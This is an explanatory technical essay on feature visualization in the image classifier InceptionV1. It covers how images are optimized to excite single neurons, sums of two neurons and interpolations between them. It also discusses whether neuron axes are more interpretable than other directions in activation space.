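# Adding and interpolating neurons in InceptionV1, and what it says about features as directions

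## The network, its neurons and images made by optimization

Feature visualization studies a neural network by making images that strongly activate a chosen part of it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, Distill) applied this method to pairs of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, and the images combined what the two neurons respond to. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. This suggests that the meaningful units inside a network may be directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, with a single neuron as the simplest case.

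### InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a convolutional neural network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It won the classification task in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing what photographs show. The network takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

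The network has 22 layers with learned weights. Most of them are in nine blocks, called mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each block applies filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs, and interpretability researchers usually treat a block as one layer. According to the introduction to a later series of Distill articles on the network, it has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. That is part of its appeal as a test bed. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) still used it eight years after the article on feature visualization.

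Neurons respond to different features at different depths. Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives the order as edges, then textures, patterns, parts and objects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a billiard-ball neuron in mixed4b, wheels and dogs on leashes in mixed4c, and a particular kind of animal snout in mixed4d. Later layers also merge features that were separate in earlier layers. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), sand and water are distinct in mixed4c but have fused by mixed5b into one response that supports the class "sandbar".

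Some neurons don't fit neatly into these stages. One neuron in mixed4e responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. In mixed5b, the last of the nine blocks, most of the optimized images are collages, and the authors could find little meaning in individual neurons.

### Neurons, directions and features

A convolutional layer is a set of learned filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, or across the output of the previous layer. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds the products. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position.

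A neuron is one such filter, applied at every position. Engineers also call it a channel, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert use "neuron" more narrowly, for a filter at a single position. The label mixed4a:476 means filter number 476 in layer mixed4a. This layer has 512 neurons and applies them to a full-sized image on a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so each image produces 196 lists of 512 activations.

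Such a list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one that responds to an absence of color and one that responds to mosaic patterns, and that at some position their activations are 3 and 4. The layer's response there is the point (3, 4) in a plane with one axis for each neuron. This plane is the layer's activation space. The layer mixed4a has 512 neurons, so its activation space has 512 axes.

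A direction in this space is a vector that gives each neuron a weight. The dot product of a response and a direction, which is the sum of each activation times its weight, measures how strongly the response points along that direction. For the response (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For the direction (1, 0) it is 3, the activation of the first neuron. Directions like (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give one neuron a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero, are the basis directions. Weights can also be negative. The direction (1, −1) measures how much more strongly the first neuron fires than the second.

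A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's ear. In the simplest case, a feature has its own neuron and so lies along a basis direction, but a feature can also combine several neurons. In a layer of three neurons, for example, wheels might raise the first two equally and leave the third alone, so that the feature "wheel" lies along (0.7, 0.7, 0). Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would find two that respond to wheels and other things, but none that responds only to wheels. The combination of the two would still track wheels well. Olah and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, as the first of three claims, all of which they labeled speculative.

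### Making an image for one neuron

Training a network changes its weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and changes the image:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network as far as the chosen neuron's layer, and average the neuron's activation over all positions.
3. Work backward through the layers to find how much that average would rise or fall if each pixel value went up slightly. These numbers are the gradient.
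4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the average, and go back to step 2.

The quantity that the loop tries to raise is the objective. For neuron *k* in a layer whose grid has *H* rows and *W* columns, it is

$$J_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{k,i,j}(x)$$

where *x* is the image and $a_{k,i,j}(x)$ is the neuron's activation at row *i* and column *j*. In practice one scores the value before the ReLU, because a neuron that the ReLU has cut to zero passes no gradient back, and the noise at the start may well leave the chosen neuron at zero.

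Averaging over positions makes the best image repeat a pattern many times, because a filter responds to the pattern wherever it appears. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation for a later version of the authors' software, contrasts this with scoring one position, which should yield a single copy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert averaged over positions for most of their images, but for complex neurons, from about mixed4c onward, they often found single-position images easier to read.

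### Where the noise comes from

The loop as described produces poor images. The objective rises, but the picture fills with fine, static-like patterns that strongly excite the neuron and mean nothing to a person. Carefully tuning the step size does not help. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images that fool a network through changes a person would hardly notice or would dismiss as noise. The objective does not require the image to resemble a photograph, and most arrangements of pixels look nothing like one.

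The way the gradient travels back to the image seems to be part of the cause. InceptionV1 halves the resolution of its grid five times, once with a filter that moves two pixels at a time and four times with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. On the way back, max-pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value. The gradient therefore arrives in a checkerboard pattern, and every step of the loop adds a little of that pattern to the image. The authors thought this was an important part of the explanation and wrote that they did not fully understand the rest.

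Later evidence supports their account of the checkerboards. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the frequencies in the gradients of another classifier, ResNet50, layer by layer. The share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. It also jumped in an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than anything the network had learned. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradient had clearly less high-frequency power.

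### How the 2017 images avoid it

Earlier researchers reduced the noise by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. Both methods work to a degree, but they also weaken edges, which are high-frequency patterns like the noise. The 2017 method instead optimizes the image in different coordinates.

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry detail, and the Fourier transform converts between the pixels and the waves. In photographs the broad waves hold far more energy. The optimizer therefore adjusts a set of wave coefficients *z*, and a fixed set of weights *w* scales them before the conversion to pixels. In the notation of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the image is

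$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and ⊙ multiplies the two sets entry by entry. The weights are large for broad waves and small for fine ones; in Lucent they fall by default in inverse proportion to the frequency. A step of a given size in *z* then changes the large shapes a lot and the fine grain only slightly. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient pushes for it step after step, so edges survive.

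Colors need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The optimizer works in color coordinates that remove this correlation, as measured in the training images.

A change of coordinates changes how fast the optimizer moves in each direction, and may change which of many good images it ends up at, but it does not change which images score best. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their change of coordinates did more than save time. Ordinary optimization kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggested it was only slow. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce the noise even with every other safeguard switched off.

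The other main safeguard is to move the image about at random before each step. In the authors' standard recipe, the program

- pads the image by 16 pixels on each side
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels
- scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels
- crops the padding away.

A patch of static that works only when its pixels line up with the network's grid loses most of its effect after a small shift or turn. A snout is still a snout. With τ for a random draw of these changes, the full problem for neuron *k* becomes

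$$z^\star = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[J_k\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w))\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over the random draws. The authors ran 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05.

None of this gives the program any knowledge of what a dog or a building looks like. Other researchers have supplied that knowledge with an image generator, optimizing only among pictures the generator can produce, and their results look much more like photographs. But a viewer can then no longer be sure whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator. This would be a serious problem for images of two neurons at once, because a good generator might produce a plausible blend by itself.

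Fel and colleagues report that the recipe fails on more recent classifiers, such as ResNet50V2 and the vision transformer ViT, no matter how many random changes one applies. They suspect that boosting low frequencies stops working in very deep models. In their own version, the strength of each wave is fixed at its average in natural photographs, and the optimizer chooses only how the waves line up.

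### Why not search photographs instead

An easier way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run the ImageNet photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. But some things tend to appear together in photographs. Pictures of billiard balls usually also show green cloth, and if a neuron's top photographs all contain both, we can't tell from them which one it detects. An image that began as noise contains only what the optimizer put there to raise the activation. Olah and colleagues describe this as establishing a causal link.

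A single optimized image can mislead because it shows only one input that strongly excites the neuron, not the whole range. The image for mixed4a:143 has eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images together, adding a term to the objective that favors differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but the fur texture remained. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and one that excited the neuron showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Photographs are therefore a useful check on optimized images, though a poor substitute for them.

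Optimization also works for combinations of neurons that no one has photographs for. If $h_{i,j}(x)$ is the list of all the layer's activations at one position, the objective for any direction *v* is

$$J_v(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} h_{i,j}(x)\cdot v$$

and when *v* is the basis direction of neuron *k*, this is $J_k$ again. Researchers now use this freedom routinely. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activations of several neurons that contribute to one prediction. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and applies random transformations much as the 2017 article did, but its targets are features that a second, smaller network has extracted from the activations of the first.

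## How two neurons are added and interpolated

The simplest direction beyond a single neuron weights two neurons equally. To visualize it, *Feature Visualization* adds the two neurons' objectives and optimizes an image for the sum in the usual way. This method, called joint optimization, produced the paper's black-and-white mosaic.

Joint optimization starts from noise and searches for one image that excites both neurons, rather than mixing two finished pictures. Averaging the pixels of a gray picture and a colorful mosaic would produce a faded mosaic with traces of the gray picture. Joint optimization instead produced a mosaic without color, presumably because removing the color excited the "black and white" neuron without reducing the "mosaic" neuron's activation much.

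Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also made series of images in which the weight moves gradually from one neuron to another. The announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows six images that run from a neuron for artistic patterns to one for lizard eyes. The first image shows abstract, colorful swirls, and the last is full of detailed eyeballs. In the code for their software library, Lucid, these two neurons are mixed4a:476 and mixed4a:460.

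### Why the sum of two neurons is a direction

Write $h_p(x)$ for the list of a layer's activations at position *p* of its grid, *N* for the number of positions, and $e_i$ for the basis direction of neuron *i*. The dot product $h_p(x)\cdot e_i$ picks out the activation of neuron *i*. For two neurons *i* and *j* in the same layer, the summed objective is therefore

$$J_i(x)+J_j(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(h_p(x)\cdot e_i+h_p(x)\cdot e_j\big)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p(x)\cdot(e_i+e_j)$$

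The right-hand side is the objective for the direction $e_i+e_j$. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, their sum is 7, which is also the dot product of (3, 4) with (1, 1). The random shifts and rotations don't change this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This works for any number of neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* adds six neurons from one layer, which is the same as optimizing along a direction with ones for those six neurons and zeros everywhere else.

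Interpolation replaces the two equal weights with 1 − *t* and *t*:

$$(1-t)\,J_i(x)+t\,J_j(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p(x)\cdot\big((1-t)\,e_i+t\,e_j\big)$$

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the direction turns from one neuron's axis to the other's. At *t* = 0.5, it is (0.5, 0.5), which points the same way as (1, 1), so the same images maximize the midpoint of the interpolation and the sum of the two neurons.

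In a 2018 notebook for Lucid, the first neuron's weights across a series of five images are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the second neuron's are the same numbers in reverse. The documentation of Lucent, the later version of the library, describes the same scheme, in which the first image uses only the first neuron, the last uses only the second, and the images between them mix the two with weights that add up to one.

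Changing the weights gradually does not guarantee that the images change gradually. Suppose only three images were possible, and they gave the two neurons activations of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third image would never have the highest score. Even with equal weights it scores 4, while the others each score 5, so the series would jump from one neuron's image to the other's. If the third image gave (7, 7) instead, it would score highest in the middle of the series. A blend therefore appears only when an image activates both neurons strongly enough to outscore the images that activate only one. The 2018 notebook points to an early sign of a blend in the second of its five images, where the art pattern starts to include round ovals.

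### Neurons from different layers

The notebook released with the article in 2017 also adds neurons from different layers. Its default pair in Lucid is mixed4b:111, labeled "large fluffy", and mixed4a:476, labeled "art". The code has six options for each neuron, from pointillist patterns in mixed3a to shoulders in mixed4e. Of the 36 possible pairs, only five lie within one layer. One of these combines mixed4a:479, labeled "B/W", with mixed4a:476, and may have produced the black-and-white mosaic.

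When the two neurons are in different layers, the derivation fails at its first step, because neither layer's list of activations contains both. The program can still optimize the summed objective, but the sum is not a direction in the activation space of mixed4a or mixed4b. One could join the two lists and find a direction in the space of the longer list. However, mixed4b computes its activations from those of mixed4a, so the joined list would describe two successive stages of processing at once. Cross-layer images can show how two neurons interact, but they are not evidence about directions within a layer.

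### The comparison with word vectors

*Feature Visualization* compares adding neurons to arithmetic on word vectors. Programs such as Word2Vec assign each word a vector, which is a list of numbers based on the words it appears with. For example, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

The algebra is much the same in both cases. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all the vectors have length one, this search is equivalent to adding each word's similarities to "king" and "woman", subtracting its similarity to "man", and choosing the word with the highest total. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for vectors of length one is their dot product. A dot product with a sum of vectors is a sum of dot products,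 which is also why adding two neurons' objectives is the same as optimizing for the sum of their directions. The searches differ because the word search chooses from a fixed vocabulary, while feature visualization builds a new image.

Levy and Goldberg also found that one large term can decide the result of such a sum. When they looked for the word that relates to Baghdad as England relates to London, the method wrongly returned Mosul, a city, instead of Iraq. Iraq was slightly more similar to England (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631). Multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them corrected this case and raised accuracy on a set of 19,544 analogy questions from 62.7% to 66.7%.

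The same problem arises with neurons. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimized images for pairs of class neurons, such as "bell pepper" and "candle", in another classifier. When they simply added the two objectives, one neuron often took over. If the bell pepper was easier to activate, the image showed a bell pepper and no candles. They therefore subtracted a penalty for the difference between the two activations:

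$$a_1+a_2-\gamma\,|a_1-a_2|$$

With γ = 1, the objective equals twice the smaller activation, so the optimizer can increase it only by raising the weaker neuron's activation. With the penalty, combining the goldfish and brambling (a kind of finch) neurons produced an image of a red brambling, and combining the prison and candle neurons produced a prison at night.

These images have two drawbacks as evidence about directions. The absolute value makes the objective nonlinear, so it no longer corresponds to a fixed direction. Nguyen and colleagues also used an image generator, which may have produced part of the blend. The 2017 method has neither drawback, but one neuron can dominate a plain sum.

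### Lining up the images in a series

Every run starts from different noise and lays out its image differently, even when the objective is the same. In a series of separately optimized images, an eye may be at the top left of one and the bottom right of the next. These differences are much larger than those from the weights, and they make the series hard to read. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later Distill article, describes two remedies, and *Feature Visualization* had used both.

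The first is to build part of every image from shared numbers:

$$P_i=\sigma(\text{unique}_i+\text{shared})$$

Here $P_i$ is the *i*-th image. One set of numbers is used only for that image, and the other is shared by all the images. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, the range required for a pixel. The shared part usually has a lower resolution. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, Lucid stretches grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells a side to full size and adds them together. Two more grids change smoothly from the first image to the last. If an eye in the same place helps several images, the optimizer can put a rough version of it in the shared part and the details in each image's own part.

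The 2018 article explains the effect with a toy problem. The goal is to minimize the function $L(z)=(z^2-1)^2$, which is lowest at *z* = 1 and *z* = −1, for two variables, *x* and *y*, from random starting points. Each variable ends at 1 or −1 regardless of the other, so they agree only half the time. The article then rewrites *x* as *u* + *s* and *y* as *v* + *s*, where *s* is shared.

Suppose *x* starts at 0.5 and *y* at −0.1. The slope of *L* is 4*z*(*z*² − 1), which is −1.5 at *x* and about 0.4 at *y*. Minimization moves against the slope, so if *x* and *y* were minimized separately, *x* would rise to 1 and *y* would fall to −1. With the shared variable, *s* moves against the sum of both slopes and rises at a rate of 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The private part of *y* falls at a rate of 0.4, so *y* as a whole rises at 0.7, crosses zero and ends at 1 along with *x*.

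The objective and its four possible solutions are the same as before, but more starting points now lead to the solutions in which *x* and *y* agree. Similarly, each image still has its own full set of numbers, so it can become any picture, but the optimizer is more likely to find pictures that line up. The 2018 notebook describes one such series, in which a yellow swirl in the top left corner gradually turns into an eye.

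The second remedy is a penalty on differences between neighboring images. In Lucent the penalty applies to the activations that the images produce in a chosen layer, and it weakens for images further apart in the series. The penalty changes the objective, so the best image for a given *t* depends on its neighbors as well as on the direction $(1-t)e_i+t\,e_j$. The 2018 notebook gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 and presents the result as mostly an aesthetic experiment. The interpolations in *Feature Visualization* include a small penalty of this kind, so their smoothness comes partly from the penalty. The series in the released 2017 notebook uses only the shared part. According to Lucent's documentation, the shared part works well enough that the penalty may be obsolete.

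### What the scores show

The Lucid notebooks print the value of the objective at the end of each run, and they include scores for three pairs of neurons. If two neurons responded to fully compatible things, one image could excite both as strongly as two separate images do, and the joint score would equal the sum of the separate scores. The sums, percentages and lower bounds below are calculated from the printed scores and do not appear in the notebooks.

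| Neurons | Scores alone | Sum | Joint score | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4b:111 and mixed4a:476 | 791.3 and 1,146.8 | 1,938.1 | 1,272.9 | 66% |
| mixed4a:476 and mixed4a:465 | 1,150.8 and 1,785.3 | 2,936.1 | 2,312.0 | 79% |
| mixed4a:476 and mixed4a:460 | 1,281.2 and 1,672.5 | 2,953.7 | 2,154.8 | 73% |

The second row comes from the introductory tutorial for Lucid. The last joint score is calculated from the total printed in one run of the 2018 notebook, where all six images of a series from 476 to 460 had to be the same picture. The weights on 476 were 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 3, and so do the weights on 460. The printed total of 6,464.3 is therefore three times the summed objective for that picture, which gives a joint score of 2,154.8.

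No notebook prints the two activations separately, but we can bound them from the totals if we assume that neither neuron activates more strongly in the joint image than it did alone. In the last pair, 460 then contributes at most 1,672.5, so 476 contributes at least 482. By the same reasoning, 460 contributes at least 874. For 476 and 465, the minimums are 527 and 1,161. So both neurons fire in both same-layer pairs, but they also compete, since their combined activation is 21% to 27% below the sum of their activations alone.

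The joint scores also suggest that the images are more than simple collages of the two neurons' separate patterns. The objective averages over positions, so a collage would score between the two neurons' separate scores, provided each pattern left the other neuron near zero. Both same-layer pairs scored about 30% above their stronger neuron alone, so at least some parts of the image must excite both neurons, or one pattern must excite both to some degree.

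The cross-layer pair is much weaker evidence. The same calculation leaves only 126 for mixed4b:111, and that figure depends on which run of neuron 476 is used for comparison. Neuron 476 alone scored 1,146.8, 1,150.8, 1,235.3 and 1,281.2 in four runs with ordinary settings. The highest of these exceeds the joint score of 1,272.9, so an image that excited only 476 could have produced that score.

This variation of about 12% between runs affects all the percentages, because each joint score comes from a single run. The runs also had not converged. Most stopped after 512 steps, while the images in the article used 2,560. Doubling the steps raised the total for the five-image series from 5,700.6 to 6,233.8. In another run, with the alignment penalty, the total fell from 7,276.9 at step 512 to 6,642.4 at step 1,024.

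The separate scores are also not upper limits. Without the random shifts and rotations, neuron 476 alone reached 2,420.1, about twice its usual score. The joint runs in the table used both, so they could not make this particular gain, but a neuron could still have beaten its separate score by a smaller amount.

For the last pair, the shared picture used pixel values, while the separate images used the wave coefficients of the 2017 method. In the tutorial, another neuron, mixed4a:2, scored 808.8 with ordinary pixels and 1,191.0 with the wave coefficients and decorrelated colors. The shared picture's score is therefore probably too low, although the comparison is inexact because that picture already used decorrelated colors. If the score is too low, 73% overstates how much 476 and 460 conflict.

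The total score for a series is less informative than the score of one joint image. The aligned six-image series from 476 to 460 in the 2017 notebook scored 7,413.6. If each image had shown only the neuron that contributed more under its weights, with nothing from the other, the total would be 7,089, based on the neurons' separate scores from 2018. The 5% difference is well within the variation between runs, so the total doesn't establish that the middle images blend the two neurons, although the blending is visible in the pictures.

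## Whether single-neuron directions are special, and what the blends prove

A layer of 512 neurons has 512 basis directions and infinitely many others. *Feature Visualization* asked whether we should expect the basis directions to be easier to interpret than the rest. If not, a neuron is one arbitrary direction among many, and there is little reason to study neurons one at a time. Two earlier experiments had given opposite answers.

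### Neurons against random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched held-out images for the ones that most strongly activated a given neuron, and then for the ones that scored highest along a random direction. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and for AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. The top digits for one neuron, for example, shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images for neurons, so the researchers concluded that the neurons' axes are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

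They judged this by eye from a few rows of images and did not count how often either kind of direction made sense. The digits were also an easy case, because with only ten kinds of image in the dataset, the top images may look alike whatever the direction.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted. They took the 256 neurons of conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, after the network had learned to recognize scenes from a collection called Places205. Their test images came with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes, and most labels marked the exact pixels. For each neuron *k*, they marked the regions $M_k$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these with the regions $L_c$ that showed a concept *c*, adding up pixels over all the images:

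$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

This ratio is the intersection over union, and a value above 0.04 counted as a match. The threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8 pixels (8/192 ≈ 0.042). Each neuron counted only for its best-matching concept, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons matched.

Bau and colleagues then rotated the activation space at random, replacing each list of activations *h* with *Qh*, where *Q* is a 256 by 256 matrix that preserves lengths and angles. Each new coordinate is a random mixture of all 256 neurons and can be scored just like a neuron. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew.

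A rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could multiply by the transpose $Q^T$ to recover *h*. In a fuller paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether training finds a solution like this. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the three layers above them to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the ordinary activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. So the rotation removed most of the matches between single coordinates and concepts but barely changed classification accuracy.

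Whether a rotation is harmless seems to depend on the network, and perhaps on where in the network the rotation occurs. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that retraining could not undo a random rotation in a small classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset, and that accuracy fell significantly.

The test by Bau and colleagues counts only labeled concepts, so a direction that responded to wet pavement would score nothing if no one had labeled wet pavement. This limit applies to both neurons and rotated coordinates, so it could explain the 80% drop only if random directions tended to detect unlabeled concepts much more than neurons did.

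The two experiments may have disagreed because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images. Zhou and colleagues found that for some random mixtures, such as the one that best matched heads, the top images looked very consistent, but the match over the whole dataset was worse than a single neuron's.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They gave no rates, and they hand-picked the random directions in their article for being interpretable, so the pictures show that such directions exist but not how common they are.

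The ReLU is a plausible reason for the neurons' advantage, because it acts on each neuron separately. It sets negative values to zero, so (3, −4) becomes (3, 0), and only the neuron axes have their own cutoff. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. Features are more likely to line up with them, but often they don't.

If training favors the neurons' axes, separately trained networks should end up with similar neurons. The evidence is mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that neurons match across networks better than randomly rotated axes do, even when the networks differ in design or training data. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports that neurons match less well between trained networks than between untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks.

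### Directions that do better than neurons

A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons mixes all of them, and its cosine with any one neuron's axis is typically about 1/16, or 0.06. The sum of two neurons, by contrast, has a cosine of 0.71 with each of their two axes and 0 with all the others. The rotation test is therefore weak evidence about sums of two neurons, or about directions that someone has searched for.

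Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tested both in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), using a layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet50 that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their score for a direction, *I*, is the average similarity between the five photographs that excite it most, as computed by a standard model of perceptual similarity. This model only roughly reproduces human judgment. It scored at most 0.71 at predicting people's choices in an earlier experiment, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

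For every pair of neurons *a* and *b* in the layer, 32,640 pairs in all, they put the two activations on a common scale, added them and calculated

$$S(a,b)=I(a+b)-\max[I(a),I(b)]$$

For most pairs *S* was negative, meaning the top photographs for the sum were less alike than those for the better of the two neurons. But for a good fraction of pairs, the sum's photographs were more alike than those of either neuron. *S* was slightly higher for pairs whose activations tend to rise together, and adding another neuron helped least when the original neuron was already easy to interpret. The experiment is close to a test of the 2017 additions, though it used another network and photographs instead of optimized images. It suggests that adding two random neurons will usually not produce anything as clear as a black-and-white mosaic.

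Klindt and colleagues also derived directions from the data. They used K-means to sort the layer's responses into groups of similar responses, and took the center of each group as a direction. With 256 groups, the same number as there are neurons, these directions scored higher than the neurons. When the researchers moved in steps from one center to a distant one, the score dropped sharply in between. The interpolations in *Feature Visualization* run between neurons rather than cluster centers, but the drop is still a reason not to assume that every point along them corresponds to a meaningful feature.

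People also find learned directions easier to interpret than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared the two in ResNet50 and another classifier, VGG16, with 481 participants. They started from 80 neurons in each network. For each neuron they

- collected the 300 photographs that excited it most
- broke the layer's activations on these photographs down into ten directions with no negative weights
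- kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly excited either a neuron or a learned direction, and nine others for contrast, then chose which of two new photographs shared the pattern of the first nine. Participants did better with the learned directions in both networks, and their advantage was larger in deeper layers. Much the same team compared six newer vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They tested only learned directions, on the grounds that neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

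Neurons thus seem to be easier to interpret than random directions, but harder than directions fitted to the network's own responses. Learning doesn't entirely explain the advantage of fitted directions, since Klindt and colleagues found that directions obtained by clustering were easier to interpret than neurons even in an untrained network. Training mainly changed what the neurons and clustered directions tracked, from colors toward classes of object.

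### What a blended image shows

In the 2017 additions, a person chose the direction by picking the black-and-white neuron, the mosaic neuron and equal weights. The optimizer would have returned an image for any other choice as well.

The resulting image shows that a single picture can excite both neurons, which the scores for same-layer pairs also support. It can't show that the network treats the sum as one feature, because the optimizer runs the network only as far as the layer that contains the two neurons. Two networks could be identical up to mixed4a but differ in later layers. One could have a later neuron that fires only when the black-and-white neuron and the mosaic neuron are both active, while the other uses the two neurons for separate purposes and never combines them. Joint optimization would produce the same images for both networks.

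We would also expect a black-and-white mosaic if the absence of color and the mosaic pattern were two separate features with one neuron each. The picture has both properties, so it would activate both neurons even if the network had no separate feature for the combination.

The sum is not a reliable detector of the combination either, because one neuron can dominate it. A colorful mosaic can score as high as a black-and-white one if it excites the mosaic neuron strongly enough.

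To test whether the network uses a direction, one could rank photographs by their score along it, as Klindt and colleagues did. If the sum is a feature, the top photographs should share the combined property. If they split into colorful mosaics and plain gray scenes, the sum probably isn't a feature.

The next layer's weights could also provide evidence that the network uses the combination of two neurons. Each filter in that layer takes a dot product with the activations of mixed4a, so its weights are a direction that the network computes. Suppose a filter gives both neurons a weight of 1, ignores the others and subtracts 6 before the ReLU. Activations of (5, 5) then give 4, while (5, 0) gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If neither neuron ever goes above 6 on photographs, this filter fires only when both are active. Finding such a filter would be good evidence that the network uses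 the combination.

One could also raise both activations while the network processes a photograph, record how the class probabilities change, and compare this with the effect of raising each activation alone. If the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, the test gives no evidence that the network treats the pair as a unit. Even if the joint effect is large, one would still need to compare it with the effects of other directions, since changing almost any pair of active neurons may change the output somewhat.

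Optimized images are more convincing evidence when the direction comes from data. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes directions learned from labeled examples of concepts such as "cat", "boat" and "pool table". Images optimized along these directions, using the random transformations from the 2017 method, were consistent with the photographs that best fit each direction, which is informative because the photographs could have shown something else.

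Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and they left open whether particularly meaningful directions exist. They did not claim to have found the network's features by adding neurons.

### Whether optimized images reflect responses to photographs

So far we have assumed that we can predict from an optimized image how a neuron will respond to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied either optimized images or photographs that strongly excited a neuron, and then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images made by the 2017 method and 92% with photographs.

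The real baseline is probably higher than 50%. Participants in this kind of experiment also see images that the neuron responds to least, so they can sometimes rule out the wrong answer without understanding the neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which give participants almost no information. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. So optimized images may have helped less than the 82% suggests, but photographs still helped more.

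Photographs had an advantage in that task, because participants had to make predictions about other photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images help people see what causes a neuron to fire. They altered photographs, for instance by covering a region, and asked participants which of two altered versions excited the neuron more. Participants did better with optimized images than with no reference images, but not substantially better than with photographs. This result is harder to discount, because optimization is supposed to be good at isolating causes.

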